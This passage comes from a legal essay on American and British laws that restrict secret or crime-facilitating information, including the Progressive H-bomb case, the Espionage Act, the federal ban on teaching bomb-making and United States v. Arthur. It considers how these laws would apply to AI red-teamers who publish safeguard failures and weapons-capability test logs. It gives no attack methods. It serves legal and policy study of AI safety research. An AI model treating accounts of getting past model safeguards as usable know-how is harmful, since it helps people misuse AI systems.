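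The magazine sent the manuscript to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The department replied that parts of it were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. When the editors refused, the government went to court under a provision of the Atomic Energy Act that lets it seek an injunction against someone who is about to break the Act.

The government's central claim was that nuclear weapons data is "born secret". Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them. On the government's reading, Restricted Data is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen working from library books. The government conceded that much of Morland's material was already public, but argued that nobody had published these ideas together before. Scientists on the magazine's side answered that a competent physicist could work them out from published material,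 including an encyclopaedia article by Edward Teller, who had helped design the bomb.

Judge Robert Warren granted the injunction in March. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb also takes a large industrial effort, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers case because those papers were historical, the government had not convincingly explained how they threatened national security, and no specific statute had covered them. He wrote that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe First Amendment rights, but that wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

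This is the reasoning of *Dennis*, in which a sufficiently terrible harm can justify restricting speech even when it is unlikely. It fits badly with the wording of the Atomic Energy Act, which required reason to believe that someone "will" use the data to injure the United States. Warren's argument rested on what might happen. The editors' motives made no difference, since the lesser offence does not depend on them. Under a reason-to-believe standard, an official warning is evidence against anyone who publishes after receiving it, so the magazine strengthened the case against itself by asking the government to check the article. A red-teamer who notifies a regulator before publishing could be in the same position.

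The government abandoned the case within six months. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a more detailed government report, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Warren still refused to lift the injunction. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected documents on nuclear weapons, set out much of the same information in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The *Press Connection*, a small paper in Madison, printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day, before the appeals court had ruled, and *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in November. Prosecutors charged nobody. No higher court has decided whether a private citizen's own work can be born secret.

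The lawsuit probably made the article more credible than the magazine could have. A reader in 1978 could not tell which of several published theories about the bomb was right, but by going to court the government revealed that a freelance writer had got close. The government thereby created what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

Secrecy has worked better in other circumstances. Mark and Scher, who offer the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, recount how physicists led by Leo Szilard withheld some of their results around 1940. One unpublished measurement indicated that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. Only a few people knew the correct result, and they chose to keep it quiet. Knowledge about how AI safeguards fail is usually more like Morland's,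 because many people with ordinary access to a product can discover the same flaw.

### How courts have read section 793

The Supreme Court's main decision on the meaning of the secrecy provisions is *Gorin v. United States* (1941). Mikhail Gorin, a Soviet citizen working in Los Angeles, had paid a civilian employee of naval intelligence for the contents of reports on Japanese activity. He argued that "national defense" was too vague to tell anyone what was illegal. The Court agreed that the phrase was broad, covering the armed forces and the "related activities of national preparedness". It upheld the law because the provisions in the case also required intent or reason to believe that the information would injure the United States or help another country, so a conviction required bad faith.

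In *Gorin*, the government did not have to show harm to the United States, since an advantage to any foreign country was enough. But the Court added that a person who passed on a report the authorities had already published would in all likelihood have no reasonable intent to give a foreign government an advantage. Learned Hand's court went further in *United States v. Heine* (1945). Heine had compiled reports on American aircraft production for Germany from magazines, books, correspondence and conversations. The court threw out his espionage conviction because the armed forces had never tried to keep the material secret. Morland's article might well have been safe under that rule. A classified government test of what an AI model can do in cyberwarfare could count as defence information under *Gorin*. A red-teamer's own discovery about a commercial chatbot normally could not, unless Congress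 copied the born-secret rule from the Atomic Energy Act.

Samuel Morison was the first person convicted at trial under the Espionage Act for giving secrets to the press. In 1984, while working as a naval intelligence analyst and part-time for a British publisher of military reference books, he sent the publisher's magazine three satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier under construction. He argued that Congress had meant the Act to punish spies, not leakers. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this in 1988 because section 793 covers disclosure to anyone "not entitled to receive" the material and makes no exception for journalists. It approved a jury instruction that an act is wilful if the person does it voluntarily, with the specific intent to do something the law forbids. Prosecutors therefore had to prove that Morison knew he was breaking the law, but not that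 he wanted to harm his country. He could hardly deny knowing this, since he held a security clearance and had signed a secrecy agreement.

The requirement helps outsiders more, as *United States v. Rosen* showed. In 2005 prosecutors charged Steven Rosen and Keith Weissman, who worked for a pro-Israel lobbying group, with conspiring to pass defence information to journalists and foreign diplomats. The two men had heard much of it from officials in conversation. Judge T. S. Ellis ruled in 2006 that the First Amendment did not bar the charges. But he held that the government must prove the men knew that the information was closely held and potentially damaging, that the recipients were not entitled to it, and that disclosing it was unlawful. Because the charges concerned information rather than documents, he also read the statute's phrase "reason to believe" as requiring bad faith, meaning a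 purpose to harm the United States or help a foreign government.

This turned one of the weaker standards into something close to a purpose requirement. An appeals court questioned in 2009 whether the statute required so much. The government dropped the charges that May, citing the burden of proving intent and the secrets a trial might expose. Later judges have mostly declined to extend Ellis's reading to government employees. In the case of John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in 2012 that prosecutors did not have to prove any intent to injure the country. The *Rosen* rule also draws an arbitrary line between spoken information and documents. Prosecutors must prove bad faith against a lobbyist who repeats what an official told him over lunch, but not against one who forwards the official's memo.

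Even Ellis wrote that someone who knowingly breaks the law by giving a classified document to the press is guilty, whether or not he sees the leak as patriotic. This is the ordinary rule that motive is different from intent. Ellsberg said that when his lawyer asked him at his 1973 trial why he had copied the Pentagon Papers, the judge would not let him answer. The judge later dismissed the case because of government misconduct, including a burglary at the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist, so no jury ruled on what he had done.

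One can defend the rule on the ground that an official with a clearance knows only some of the relevant facts and may be wrong about what a disclosure will reveal. A general public-interest defence would also let thousands of employees decide for themselves which secrets deserve protection, and a trial over whether one of them decided well might expose other secrets. These arguments are much weaker for people who never agreed to keep the secret. They also do not explain why a judge may consider motive at sentencing when the jury may not consider it in reaching the verdict, which is what makes someone a felon.

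The prosecution of Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, came closest to testing whether publishing is a crime under section 793. In 2019 a grand jury charged him with 17 offences under the Espionage Act for soliciting, receiving and disclosing American military and diplomatic files. Three counts were for posting documents that named people who had helped American forces and diplomats. Justice Department officials said that he was no journalist and had put those people in danger. Press groups replied that reporters also ask sources for secret documents and publish them, and that the statute contains no definition of a journalist that would exempt them.

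Assange pleaded guilty in June 2024 to one count of conspiring to obtain and disclose defence information. The judge sentenced him to the 62 months he had already spent in a British prison. He told her that he had believed the First Amendment protected what he was doing, but accepted that such a case would have been hard to win. That belief might have supported an argument that he had not acted "willfully". Because he pleaded guilty, no jury considered that argument and no appeals court ruled on the publication counts. The plea is not binding precedent, but prosecutors now have a conviction for conduct that overlapped substantially with reporting.

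### A purpose test written for journalists

Congress passed the 1982 Act in response to a campaign to name CIA officers. Philip Agee, a former officer who had turned against the agency, and a few small magazines published hundreds of names in the 1970s. In December 1975 gunmen killed Richard Welch, the CIA's station chief in Athens, after his name appeared in print. Members of Congress wanted to stop the naming without making criminals of reporters who covered the CIA.

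The Act punishes insiders most severely. An official who has had authorised access to an agent's identity and intentionally reveals it now faces up to 15 years in prison. An outsider who reveals an identity commits an offence only if they do so in the course of "a pattern of activities intended to identify and expose covert agents", which Congress defined as a series of acts with a common purpose. The outsider must also know that the information identifies an agent whose role the government is trying to conceal.

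Congress argued for two years over whether the prosecution should also have to prove that the outsider intended to impair American intelligence work. Some members, including Senator Joseph Biden, wanted this requirement. Senator John Chafee thought intent would be too hard to prove against people who could claim they only wanted to reform the CIA, and his version, which required only "reason to believe" that the work would be impaired, won. Critics feared that without a requirement to prove intent to harm, the law would cover ordinary reporting. The House and Senate negotiators answered in their report on the final text that the words "intended to identify and expose" would protect such reporting. They meant the law for people who made a business of naming agents. Journalists investigating an intelligence failure, scholars studying policy and private organisations enforcing their own membership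 rules would be safe, they reasoned, because any exposure of an agent would be incidental to some other aim.

This test is better designed than an intent-to-harm test because it depends on the immediate aim of what someone did over a period of time, not on what he privately hoped would follow. A jury can often see that aim from the work itself. A column that only lists names looks very different from an investigation of a failed operation that identifies the officer in charge. The requirement of a pattern also spares someone who names an agent once. But the distinction is harder to draw when a newspaper runs a long series on illegal operations and decides, for good reasons, that the public should know who ran them.

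Prosecutors have rarely used the Act, and apparently only against insiders. Sharon Scranage, a CIA clerk in Ghana, pleaded guilty in 1985 after passing names to a Ghanaian agent. Kiriakou pleaded guilty in 2012 to disclosing a covert officer's name to a journalist and was sentenced to 30 months in prison under a deal that ended the section 793 charges. After officials told reporters in 2003 that Valerie Plame worked for the CIA, a special prosecutor investigated for years but charged no one under the Act. The outsider clause may have worked without a trial, since one of the magazines it targeted stopped printing names shortly before the law took effect. Because no one appears to have been charged under the clause, no court has decided whether it protects journalists as its drafters promised.

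A legislature could not protect security researchers by copying the clause into an AI law. A red-teamer's job is to find and expose safeguard failures, which she does repeatedly and with a common purpose. A ban on "a pattern of activities intended to identify and expose" weaknesses in AI systems would therefore cover her work but not that of a vandal who posted a single exploit. The 1982 Act could protect journalists on the basis of their immediate aim only because naming agents was incidental to journalism. To protect researchers, a statute would have to require proof of some further aim, such as helping people commit crimes.

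### Sources and reporters since 2025

In the recent cases, prosecutors have not charged an American news organisation for publishing secrets, but the investigations have involved reporters much more than before. In April 2025 the Justice Department withdrew the previous administration's policy that had largely stopped prosecutors from seeking journalists' records and testimony in leak cases.

In January 2026, FBI agents searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter, and took her phone, laptops and other devices. They were looking for evidence against Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a government contractor. A grand jury then charged him with five counts of sending her classified information and one of keeping it, each carrying up to ten years in prison (Cole, Polantz and Voytek, 2026, *Justice Department charges ex-government contractor with leaking to Washington Post reporter*).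 He pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged Natanson or the *Post*. The mental element of section 793 might protect her at a trial, but it could not prevent the search. To search a reporter's home, investigators need reason to think it contains evidence of somebody's crime, and the reporter's own intentions need not matter.

Magistrate Judge William Porter, who had approved the search, ruled in February that the court, not the government, would search the devices. Natanson's lawyers said the seizure had cut into her contact with more than 1,000 sources (Cole, 2026, *Judge bars Justice Department from searching through devices seized from Washington Post*). Porter found that it had restrained her First Amendment rights, but he let the government keep the material that its warrant covered. He also criticised prosecutors for not mentioning the Privacy Protection Act of 1980 when they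 applied for the warrant (CBS News, *Judge blocks DOJ from searching Washington Post reporter's phone and laptop*). The Act restricts searches for the work of reporters who are not themselves suspects. The government normally cannot get round this by treating possession of the leaked material as the reporter's crime, but Congress made an exception for sections 793 and 798 and the offences of disclosing Restricted Data, so the safe harbour is weakest for reporters who cover national security.

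Other reporters have fared somewhat better. In July the government admitted legal errors and withdrew subpoenas that would have made three *New York Times* reporters testify about their sources for articles on the President's jet, which Qatar donated (Sisak, Tucker and Neumeister, 2026, *Government withdraws subpoenas of 3 reporters for The New York Times*).

In October the FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, a contractor who had worked for the CIA, and accused him of leaking to a journalist who publishes an independent newsletter. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist*, the evidence includes database logs, phone records and his reading of the newsletter at work. The FBI's affidavit also describes Brinksman and the journalist exchanging edits on a draft article in which investigators had found no classified information.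 Exchanging such edits is not a crime, but in a case about conspiracy or willingness to help, prosecutors could use them as evidence, much as Debs's prosecutors used his endorsement of an anti-war programme.

The government also charged James Comey, the former FBI director, over a disclosure to the *New York Times*. His lawyers say in the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Former FBI director charged with leaking defense information* that both counts concern a single disclosure, which someone else allegedly made on 5 October 2016, and that two earlier investigations ended without charges. Prosecutors filed the case exactly ten years after that date, which is the time limit for such offences. Freedom of the Press Foundation, which campaigns to reform the law, argues in *Espionage Act* (2026) that the charges came too late and that the Act's vagueness makes it useful for political grudges. No court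 has yet tested either claim in Comey's case, but the Act covers so many officials who talk to reporters that prosecutors have a great deal of choice over whom to charge.

A person can violate Section 793 without giving information to a journalist. In 2025 a grand jury charged John Bolton, a former national security adviser, under the section with sending secret material to relatives and keeping it at home. FOX 5 DC's *Former Trump adviser John Bolton sentenced to 6 months* (2026) reported that a judge sentenced him to six months in December 2026. Prosecutors called his conduct reckless.

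The Fourth Circuit limited leak investigations in November 2026. The government had obtained an order for 18 months of journalists' LinkedIn records after their outlet described a secret military operation. The journalists had published nearly 1,000 stories in that time, and fewer than 5 per cent appeared related to the leak, according to TheWrap's *Appeals Court Rebukes Trump DOJ Over Demand for Journalists' LinkedIn Records*. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson, who had voted to uphold Morison's conviction in 1988, wrote for a unanimous court that the order would expose confidential sources unconnected with the case. The court told the trial judge to narrow the order but refused to cancel it.

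## The United States ban on teaching bomb-making

The secrecy laws mostly protect facts that the government has tried to keep to itself. Anyone can read about bomb-making in a public library, but in 1999 Congress made it a crime to teach it in some circumstances. Section 842(p) of the federal criminal code defines those circumstances by what the speaker intends or knows, which makes it the closest American model for a ban on sharing dangerous know-how.

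The section may already apply to some AI research. It covers information "pertaining to, in whole or in part" the making or use of explosives and weapons of mass destruction, which it defines to include biological weapons. A safety researcher who publishes tests of how much a model helps with biological weapons could be distributing such information. If so, the researcher avoids committing a crime only because they don't want anyone to build the weapon and don't know of a reader who plans to.

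### From Oklahoma City to a Justice Department study

In April 1995 Timothy McVeigh blew up a federal office building in Oklahoma City, killing 168 people. Within hours someone had posted instructions for a similar bomb on the internet, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), a legal guide for members of Congress. In June Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed to punish anyone who teaches or distributes information on making explosives and "intends or knows" that somebody will use it for a crime. The Senate approved her amendment by voice vote, although Senator Orrin Hatch pointed out that many people teach the making and use of explosives legitimately. House and Senate negotiators then replaced the ban with an order for the Attorney General to study the question. Senator Joe Biden tried to restore the ban and lost by three votes.

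The Department of Justice (1997) answered with its *Report on the Availability of Bombmaking Information*. Its staff found at least 50 publications mostly about bomb-making in the Library of Congress, and more than 110 texts through a single website. The evidence that criminals used such material was often circumstantial, such as manuals found among the belongings of people who had built or planned to build bombs. But a suspect in a Kansas bombing case admitted working from a *Reader's Digest* article about the hunt for a man who had murdered a judge. The report named manuals and quoted from some of them. The staff had considered whether this would help criminals and decided it wouldn't, because the material was already so easy to find.

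The Department of Justice concluded that existing law left two main gaps. Under the ordinary law on aiding and abetting, a helper must share the criminal's purpose, and somebody must actually commit the crime. Learned Hand had written in 1938 that this purpose has "nothing whatever to do with the probability that the forbidden result" will follow. If a teacher wanted to help a bomber and the police caught the bomber before the attack, prosecutors often had no charge that fitted the teacher. They had a similar problem with a bookseller who knew what his customer was planning but did not care whether the plan succeeded.

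Congress had passed a narrower law on dangerous teaching in 1968, after several summers of riots. Section 231 of the criminal code punishes anyone who teaches how to make or use guns or explosives, or teaches techniques that can injure people, "knowing or having reason to know or intending" that someone will use the lesson in a civil disorder. Read literally, it covers a karate instructor who did not know that a pupil would use the lessons this way but had reason to know.

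Two appeals courts declined to read the ban literally. In *National Mobilization Committee v. Foran* (1969), the Seventh Circuit held that the intent requirement exempted "innocent or inadvertent conduct", but did not explain how it read the words "reason to know". In *United States v. Featherston* (1972), the Fifth Circuit borrowed the idea of bad faith from *Gorin*, the 1941 decision on defence secrets, and required proof that the teacher intended or knew that his pupils would use the lesson in a disorder.

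### How Congress arrived at two offences

The word "knows" in Feinstein's amendment created a problem for prosecutors, because knowledge of a future event normally requires practical certainty. A bookseller whose customer announces a bombing plan may believe him but not be certain that he will carry it out, since he could lose his nerve. The Department of Justice therefore proposed requiring the speaker to know what the recipient intends now, rather than what he will do later. Prosecutors would then only have to show that the speaker was aware of a "high probability" that the recipient had a criminal plan.

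This made conviction easier, but the department limited the proposed offence to people who gave the information to a "particular person", so a publisher could turn away one dangerous buyer and go on selling to everyone else. The department thought such an offence would probably be constitutional, though it called the matter "far from certain" because the law would punish people who shared lawfully obtained facts and wished no harm. It quoted the legal scholar Kent Greenawalt, who feared that people would stay silent even when the chance of criminal use was modest, because they would not trust prosecutors and jurors to judge that chance well.

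The department also considered "reasonable cause to believe", a standard Congress had just adopted for people who hand over actual explosives. It warned that courts were more likely to strike down a speech offence with this wording, because a publisher who had heard of suspicious people among his readers might stop publishing altogether.

The Department of Justice proposed a separate offence for speakers who want crimes to happen, which did not require a particular recipient. It insisted that prosecutors must prove the speaker actually had that purpose. Courts could not presume it from the natural consequences of publication, as the Ninth Circuit had in *Shaffer*. The department admitted that purpose would be hard to prove against a publisher who had never dealt with a criminal. Prosecutors might succeed if the purpose was stated in the manual, if the publisher marketed the manual to criminals,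 or if the information had no lawful use.

The Senate twice added the ban to defence bills, but negotiators removed it both times. Congress passed it in 1999, with little comment, in a bill for the relief of the energy company Kerr-McGee. Either offence carries a prison sentence of up to 20 years.

| Text | Recipient | State of mind | Crime in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 231 (1968) | "any other person" | "knowing or having reason to know or intending" unlawful use | Civil disorder |
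| Feinstein's amendment (1995) | Anyone | "intends or knows" | Any federal crime, and some others |
| Justice Department's knowledge offence (1997 draft) | "any particular person" | Knowing that this person intends criminal use | Any federal crime, and many state crimes |
| Section 842(p)(2)(A) (1999) | Anyone | "with the intent" that someone use it | Federal crime of violence |
| Section 842(p)(2)(B) (1999) | "any person" | "knowing that such person intends" to use it | Federal crime of violence |

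Congress narrowed the department's draft by limiting both offences to federal crimes of violence. It also dropped the word "particular" from offence (B). Under the draft, an accused publisher could have argued that he had sold to the public, not to any particular person. Under the final text, he has to base that defence on the words "such person".

### The publisher of a murder manual

The department had written its report with a lawsuit in mind. In 1993 James Perry, a hired killer, murdered three people in Maryland, following instructions in *Hit Man*, a book he had bought by mail from Paladin Press. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. To get a quick ruling on the First Amendment, and for that purpose only, Paladin conceded that it had intended criminals to use the book and had known that they would. It claimed that the book also had other readers, including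 crime novelists, police officers and people who merely fantasise about crime.

The trial judge ruled for Paladin in 1996 despite the concession. He held that *Brandenburg*, with its requirement of imminent lawless action, protects people who distribute instructions whatever their intent. The Department of Justice told Congress that he was wrong, and pointed out that courts convict people who teach taxpayers how to cheat on returns due months later.

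The Fourth Circuit reversed the trial judge in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* in November 1997, citing the department's report in support. It held that the First Amendment did not prevent the families from suing a publisher who had intended to help murderers. It did not decide whether a publisher could be liable without that intent, but said that in some contexts the Constitution might bar liability for "mere foreseeability or knowledge" that someone could misuse the information.

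Paladin settled in 1999 and stopped selling the book, so no jury decided whether the publisher had wanted readers to commit murder or, as Volokh suspects, had only wanted sales. *Rice* is therefore good authority on what follows once a court has established a publisher's intent, but it offers little guidance on how to prove that intent.

### *United States v. Arthur*

Christopher Arthur ran a business in North Carolina that sold manuals and training to people who expected to defend themselves against a tyrannical government. In 2020, after a fatal incident involving one of his customers, the FBI searched the customer's home and found live bombs identical to ones described in Arthur's manuals. The FBI then sent an informant, known in the case as Buckshot, who paid Arthur for a lesson. Buckshot told him that federal agents had been to his house and would probably come back, and that he would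 be ready for them. Arthur spent three hours teaching him to fortify the house, including with explosives, and offered to help design and build one of the traps.

Prosecutors charged Arthur under offence (B) for this lesson. They did not charge him for the manuals, although a real bomb-builder had owned six of them. The jury also convicted him of eight weapons offences. The judge imposed the maximum of 240 months for the lesson and a further 60 for one of the weapons, 300 in total.

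As an FBI informant, Buckshot presumably had no plan to kill anyone. Strictly speaking, a person cannot know something that is false, so it is unclear what Arthur "knew". He did not raise this issue on appeal. If courts treat an informant's invented plan as enough to prove knowledge, an investigator could email a red-teamer, describe a fictitious crime and wait to see whether she answers his technical question.

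Arthur argued that offence (B) was overbroad, meaning that it punished so much protected speech by other people that the court should strike it down for everyone. He did not claim that the First Amendment protected his own lesson. Under the overbreadth test, which the Supreme Court had recently restated in *United States v. Hansen* (2023), a law's unconstitutional applications must be "realistic, not fanciful", and there must be far too many of them relative to the lawful ones.

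On 3 December 2025 the Fourth Circuit rejected Arthur's challenge by two votes to one in *United States v. Christopher Arthur*. Judge Agee (2025) held for the majority that offence (B) mostly punishes "speech integral to criminal conduct", which the First Amendment does not protect. The category comes from *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), in which a union picketed an ice distributor to force it into an agreement that broke state trade law. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect an illegal scheme merely because people used words to carry it out. Judges have since applied the category to conspiracy, solicitation, extortion, perjury, and aiding and abetting.

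Agee compared teaching Buckshot to make explosives with supplying them to him. Supplying explosives to a man who said he wanted to kill federal agents would plainly have been integral to his crime, and Agee considered teaching him to make them "functionally no different". The comparison is persuasive for Arthur, who advised on defending a particular house against particular people. It is weaker for a shop assistant who sells a chemistry textbook to a customer who tells an alarming story. Agee reasoned that the criminal would lack the means to commit his crime without the forbidden communication, but this customer could get the same information from a library.

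Arthur objected that the established examples of integral speech require the speaker to intend a crime, whereas offence (B) requires only knowledge. Agee agreed that many of them require intent, but replied that neither the Supreme Court nor his own court had limited the category to such cases. He noted that the court in *Rice* had expressly declined to settle the point. In his view, someone who deliberately gives bomb-making instructions to a person he knows to be planning a violent crime is helping with that crime, whether or not he wants it to happen.

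Arthur's case was a poor test of the difference, because prosecutors could probably have convicted him under offence (A) as well. At sentencing, the trial judge found that he was "encouraging and contributing to the murder or attempted murder" of federal officers.

### Timing and the recipient

At oral argument, Arthur's lawyer raised the situation that matters most to publishers, in which a speaker releases information to a wide audience and later discovers that someone in that audience is planning a crime. The lawyer said the speaker would then have to withdraw the material or risk prison.

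Agee answered that the knowledge must exist at the time of the teaching or distribution. In his example, Person A sends a book on bomb-making to ten people. One of them, Person B, then tells Person A that he plans to use it for a violent crime. Person A has committed no offence, because he had finished distributing the book before he learned of the plan. On this reading, the locksmith could leave his video up even after the police told him that thieves were learning from it.

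The example doesn't quite fit the internet. Person A mailed his books and had nothing more to do with them, but a website sends out a new copy each time someone opens the page. A red-teamer might publish an account of a safeguard failure on Monday, get an email on Tuesday from a stranger saying how he plans to use it, and have him download the file on Wednesday. Agee seems to regard publication as complete on Monday, since he thought that a speaker who only failed to take material down would probably not be liable. A court could decide instead that she distributed the file to the stranger on Wednesday, knowing his plans. Her position would certainly be worse if she replied to his email with further details.

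She has a second defence in the words "such person". Agee observed in a footnote that they suggest speech aimed at specified people, "rather than just sent out into the ether". The government had argued that offence (A), which requires intent, was the more natural charge for broad publication, and he called this "a good point". If later courts agree, prosecutors will have to prove purpose against anyone who publishes to the world, and (B) will cover only speech directed at specified recipients. This would restore the limit Congress removed when it deleted "particular". It would be an excellent rule for researchers and journalists, but the majority said it did not need to decide the issue, so the remark is not binding.

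### Judge Gregory's dissent

Judge Roger Gregory accepted that Congress could punish what Arthur had done, but he objected to how much else the statute's wording covers. Courts have held that petrol counts as an "explosive" under the statute's definition, and one court held the same of methane released into the air. The information need only pertain "in part" to making or using an explosive. A university lecture on combustion or even on potential energy could qualify, so the knowledge requirement is almost the only thing that separates crime from teaching.

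Gregory thought the law's knowledge requirement too weak to protect lecturers. Courts let juries infer knowledge when a defendant has deliberately avoided finding something out. He cited the convictions of a pharmacist who bought medicines at suspiciously low prices and of a man who didn't ask where the money he received came from. A lecturer might similarly face prosecution if an audience member had sent a letter describing violent plans, or wore a T-shirt suggesting a taste for violence.

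The T-shirt is a bad example. The Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, that a wilfully blind person must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A lecturer who merely notices a T-shirt does neither. The letter is a better example, because a lecturer who believes it has the knowledge that the statute requires. The Justice Department answered in 1997 that a speaker need only refuse the one dangerous recipient. A mail-order bookseller can do that easily, but a lecturer in an open hall may not know which listener wrote the letter, and someone who publishes a file online can't exclude one reader.

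Gregory's deeper complaint was that offence (B) makes liability depend on the listener's intent instead of the speaker's. Speakers are often unsure what a listener is planning, even though they always know their own intent, so a cautious speaker will say less. Agee thought it would be hard to prove that a speaker knew the listener's intent, and pointed out that this seemed to be one of the first prosecutions under (B) in 26 years. Gregory thought this missed the point, because a speaker who worries about the cost of a trial may keep quiet even if a jury would acquit her.

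He drew this argument from *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of unwanted messages to a singer, and Colorado convicted him because a reasonable person would have found them threatening. The Supreme Court held that the state also had to prove something about his state of mind, since people "steer wide of the unlawful zone" when they fear a mistake. But the Court required only recklessness, which is easier to prove than knowledge, so *Counterman* seems to help the majority in *Arthur*.

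Gregory can reply that Counterman had to judge only how his own messages would sound, and that threats have little value to anyone. The Court also said in *Counterman* that incitement requires a stricter standard than threats because it is so close to political dissent, but it did not say which standard applies to instructions.

Gregory argued that speech is integral to a crime only if it is the means of committing some underlying offence, as a demand for money is in extortion. Otherwise Congress could make any speech criminal and then call it integral to the crime of having spoken. The underlying offence here is the recipient's act of violence, and explaining something to the recipient is not committing that act. Every earlier example of speech integral to crime that Gregory knew of also required the speaker to intend the crime.

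Gregory found support in *Hansen*. The defendant had sold noncitizens a worthless route to citizenship and was charged under a law against encouraging or inducing people to live in the country illegally. The Supreme Court upheld the law only after reading those verbs to mean intentionally soliciting or facilitating an unlawful act. It explained that speech "intended to bring about a particular unlawful act has no social value". A textbook still has social value even if one of its buyers is a criminal. Gregory added that punishing one speaker does little to stop a determined reader, because the government's own 1997 report had described bomb-making information as freely available.

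Gregory's account of the precedents is more careful than the majority's, and it shows that the majority extended an old category to a new kind of case. His conclusion is harder to accept. Striking down offence (B) would have spared lecturers, whom nobody had tried to prosecute, but it would also have protected future defendants like Arthur if they cared only about their fee. Even Volokh's proposal, which protects most crime-facilitating speech, would allow punishment in a case like Arthur's. A court could have met most of Gregory's concerns by holding that (B) requires a specified recipient, which the majority only suggested.

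### How prosecutors use the statute

The ruling binds federal courts in five states, from Maryland to South Carolina. It is unclear whether Arthur asked the full Fourth Circuit to rehear the case or petitioned the Supreme Court. Law360's litigation tracker, *US v. Christopher Arthur* (2024), listed no coverage after the December decision when it was archived in February 2026.

Five weeks after *Arthur*, the same appeals court threw out the remaining convictions of Ali Al-Timimi, an Islamic lecturer whom a Virginia jury had found guilty in 2005 of soliciting others to wage war against the United States. Judge Wynn (2026) wrote in *Acquittal on Appeal* that the government may imprison people for speech only if the speech falls within "a narrow and well-defined category" that the First Amendment does not protect. The court found Al-Timimi's words deeply offensive, but he had not urged a concrete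 criminal plan. Nor had he given operational help with any particular offence, as Arthur had done for a man with a stated target.

In cases about online material, prosecutors have mostly relied on the defendant's purpose. Asia Siddiqui and Noelle Velentzas, two New York women who had studied bomb-making with an undercover officer, pleaded guilty in 2019 to teaching and distributing bomb-making information, intending someone to use it for violence. In 2024 a grand jury in California charged two alleged leaders of Terrorgram, a white-supremacist network on the messaging service Telegram, with crimes including two counts of distributing bomb-making instructions.

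An earlier case is more worrying for people who host other people's material. Sherman Austin, a young anarchist in California, ran a website carrying a guide for protesters that included information on explosives. He said somebody else had written the guide, but he pleaded guilty under offence (A) and in 2003 received a year in prison. He explained that he feared a far longer sentence if he went to trial and a judge treated the case as terrorism. His fear was reasonable. In Arthur's case, the terrorism provision in the federal sentencing guidelines raised the recommended term from 168–210 months to 1,140 months. A defendant who had no criminal purpose may still plead guilty and accept a year in prison rather than risk a jury not believing her.

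## Britain's offence of holding information useful to a terrorist

Section 58 of Britain's *Terrorism Act 2000* makes it a crime to collect, record or possess information "likely to be useful to a person committing or preparing an act of terrorism". A researcher may commit this offence by keeping a single bomb manual on her laptop. Under the American law on teaching bomb-making, she would break the law only if she passed on the manual's contents with a criminal purpose, or to someone she knew had one. British prosecutors do not have to show that she sympathises with terrorists, plans anything herself or means to show the manual to anyone. She has a defence if she had a "reasonable excuse".

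Parliament raised the maximum sentence from ten years to fifteen in 2019. Prosecutors use section 58 regularly. As Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation from 2019 to 2026, the barrister Jonathan Hall reported to Parliament each year on how these laws work. *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025) groups section 58 with the offences of encouraging terrorism and spreading terrorist publications. These three offences together made up 25 of the 55 terrorism offences prosecuted in 2023.

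The case for such a law is that somebody with a manual and a grievance may be only days from an attack, and police who wait for proof of his purpose may be too late. Hall accepts this but admits that nobody can be certain that every convicted terrorist offender would have carried out an attack. At his request, the Howard League for Penal Reform, a charity, commissioned a review of 24 terrorism cases involving autistic defendants. Fourteen of the cases concerned documents, and at least half of the 24 defendants claimed that a fascination with weapons, rather than an ideology, had drawn them in.

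### Which information counts

In *R v K* (2008), the Court of Appeal narrowed section 58 to documents likely to give practical assistance to a terrorist, which excludes documents that merely encourage terrorism. Read literally, the section would cover even a railway timetable, since a bomber might need to know when the station is busy. Prosecutors may call evidence to explain what a document contains, but they may not use other evidence to show that the owner of an innocuous document meant to use it for terrorism.

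In June 2008, the Court of Appeal applied the ruling and quashed the section 58 conviction of Samina Malik, a Heathrow shop worker whom newspapers called the "lyrical terrorist" because she wrote poems about beheadings. The jury had convicted her for a collection that included both weapons manuals and ideological tracts, and it might have relied on documents that were of no practical use to anyone.

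The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, defined the test more narrowly in *R v G; R v J* (2009), holding that the information must by its very nature be designed to provide practical assistance to a terrorist. This excludes timetables and street maps, which ordinary people use every day. But the information need not be useful only to terrorists. Advice on where to get explosives can qualify even though it would help a bank robber just as much.

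This test treats AI research findings differently from the data behind them. Suppose a safety researcher reports that a model correctly answered seven out of ten questions about making a weapon. The score gives a terrorist very little practical help. Her log of the seven answers could give much more, but she has to keep it if other scientists are to check her work. An account of how to get past a model's safeguards is harder to classify. It doesn't explain how to attack anyone, and most people who would use it want something other than terrorism, so it probably falls outside the section unless it also contains the dangerous answers.

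According to the summary in *Regina v G; Regina v J*, the prosecution must also prove that the defendant possessed the material and knew what it contained. He need not know that possessing it is illegal. Section 58's mental element therefore concerns the document, not the use anyone might make of it. If Parliament passed an equivalent law about bicycle theft, the locksmith from the first section would satisfy this element by knowing that his video shows how to open a lock.

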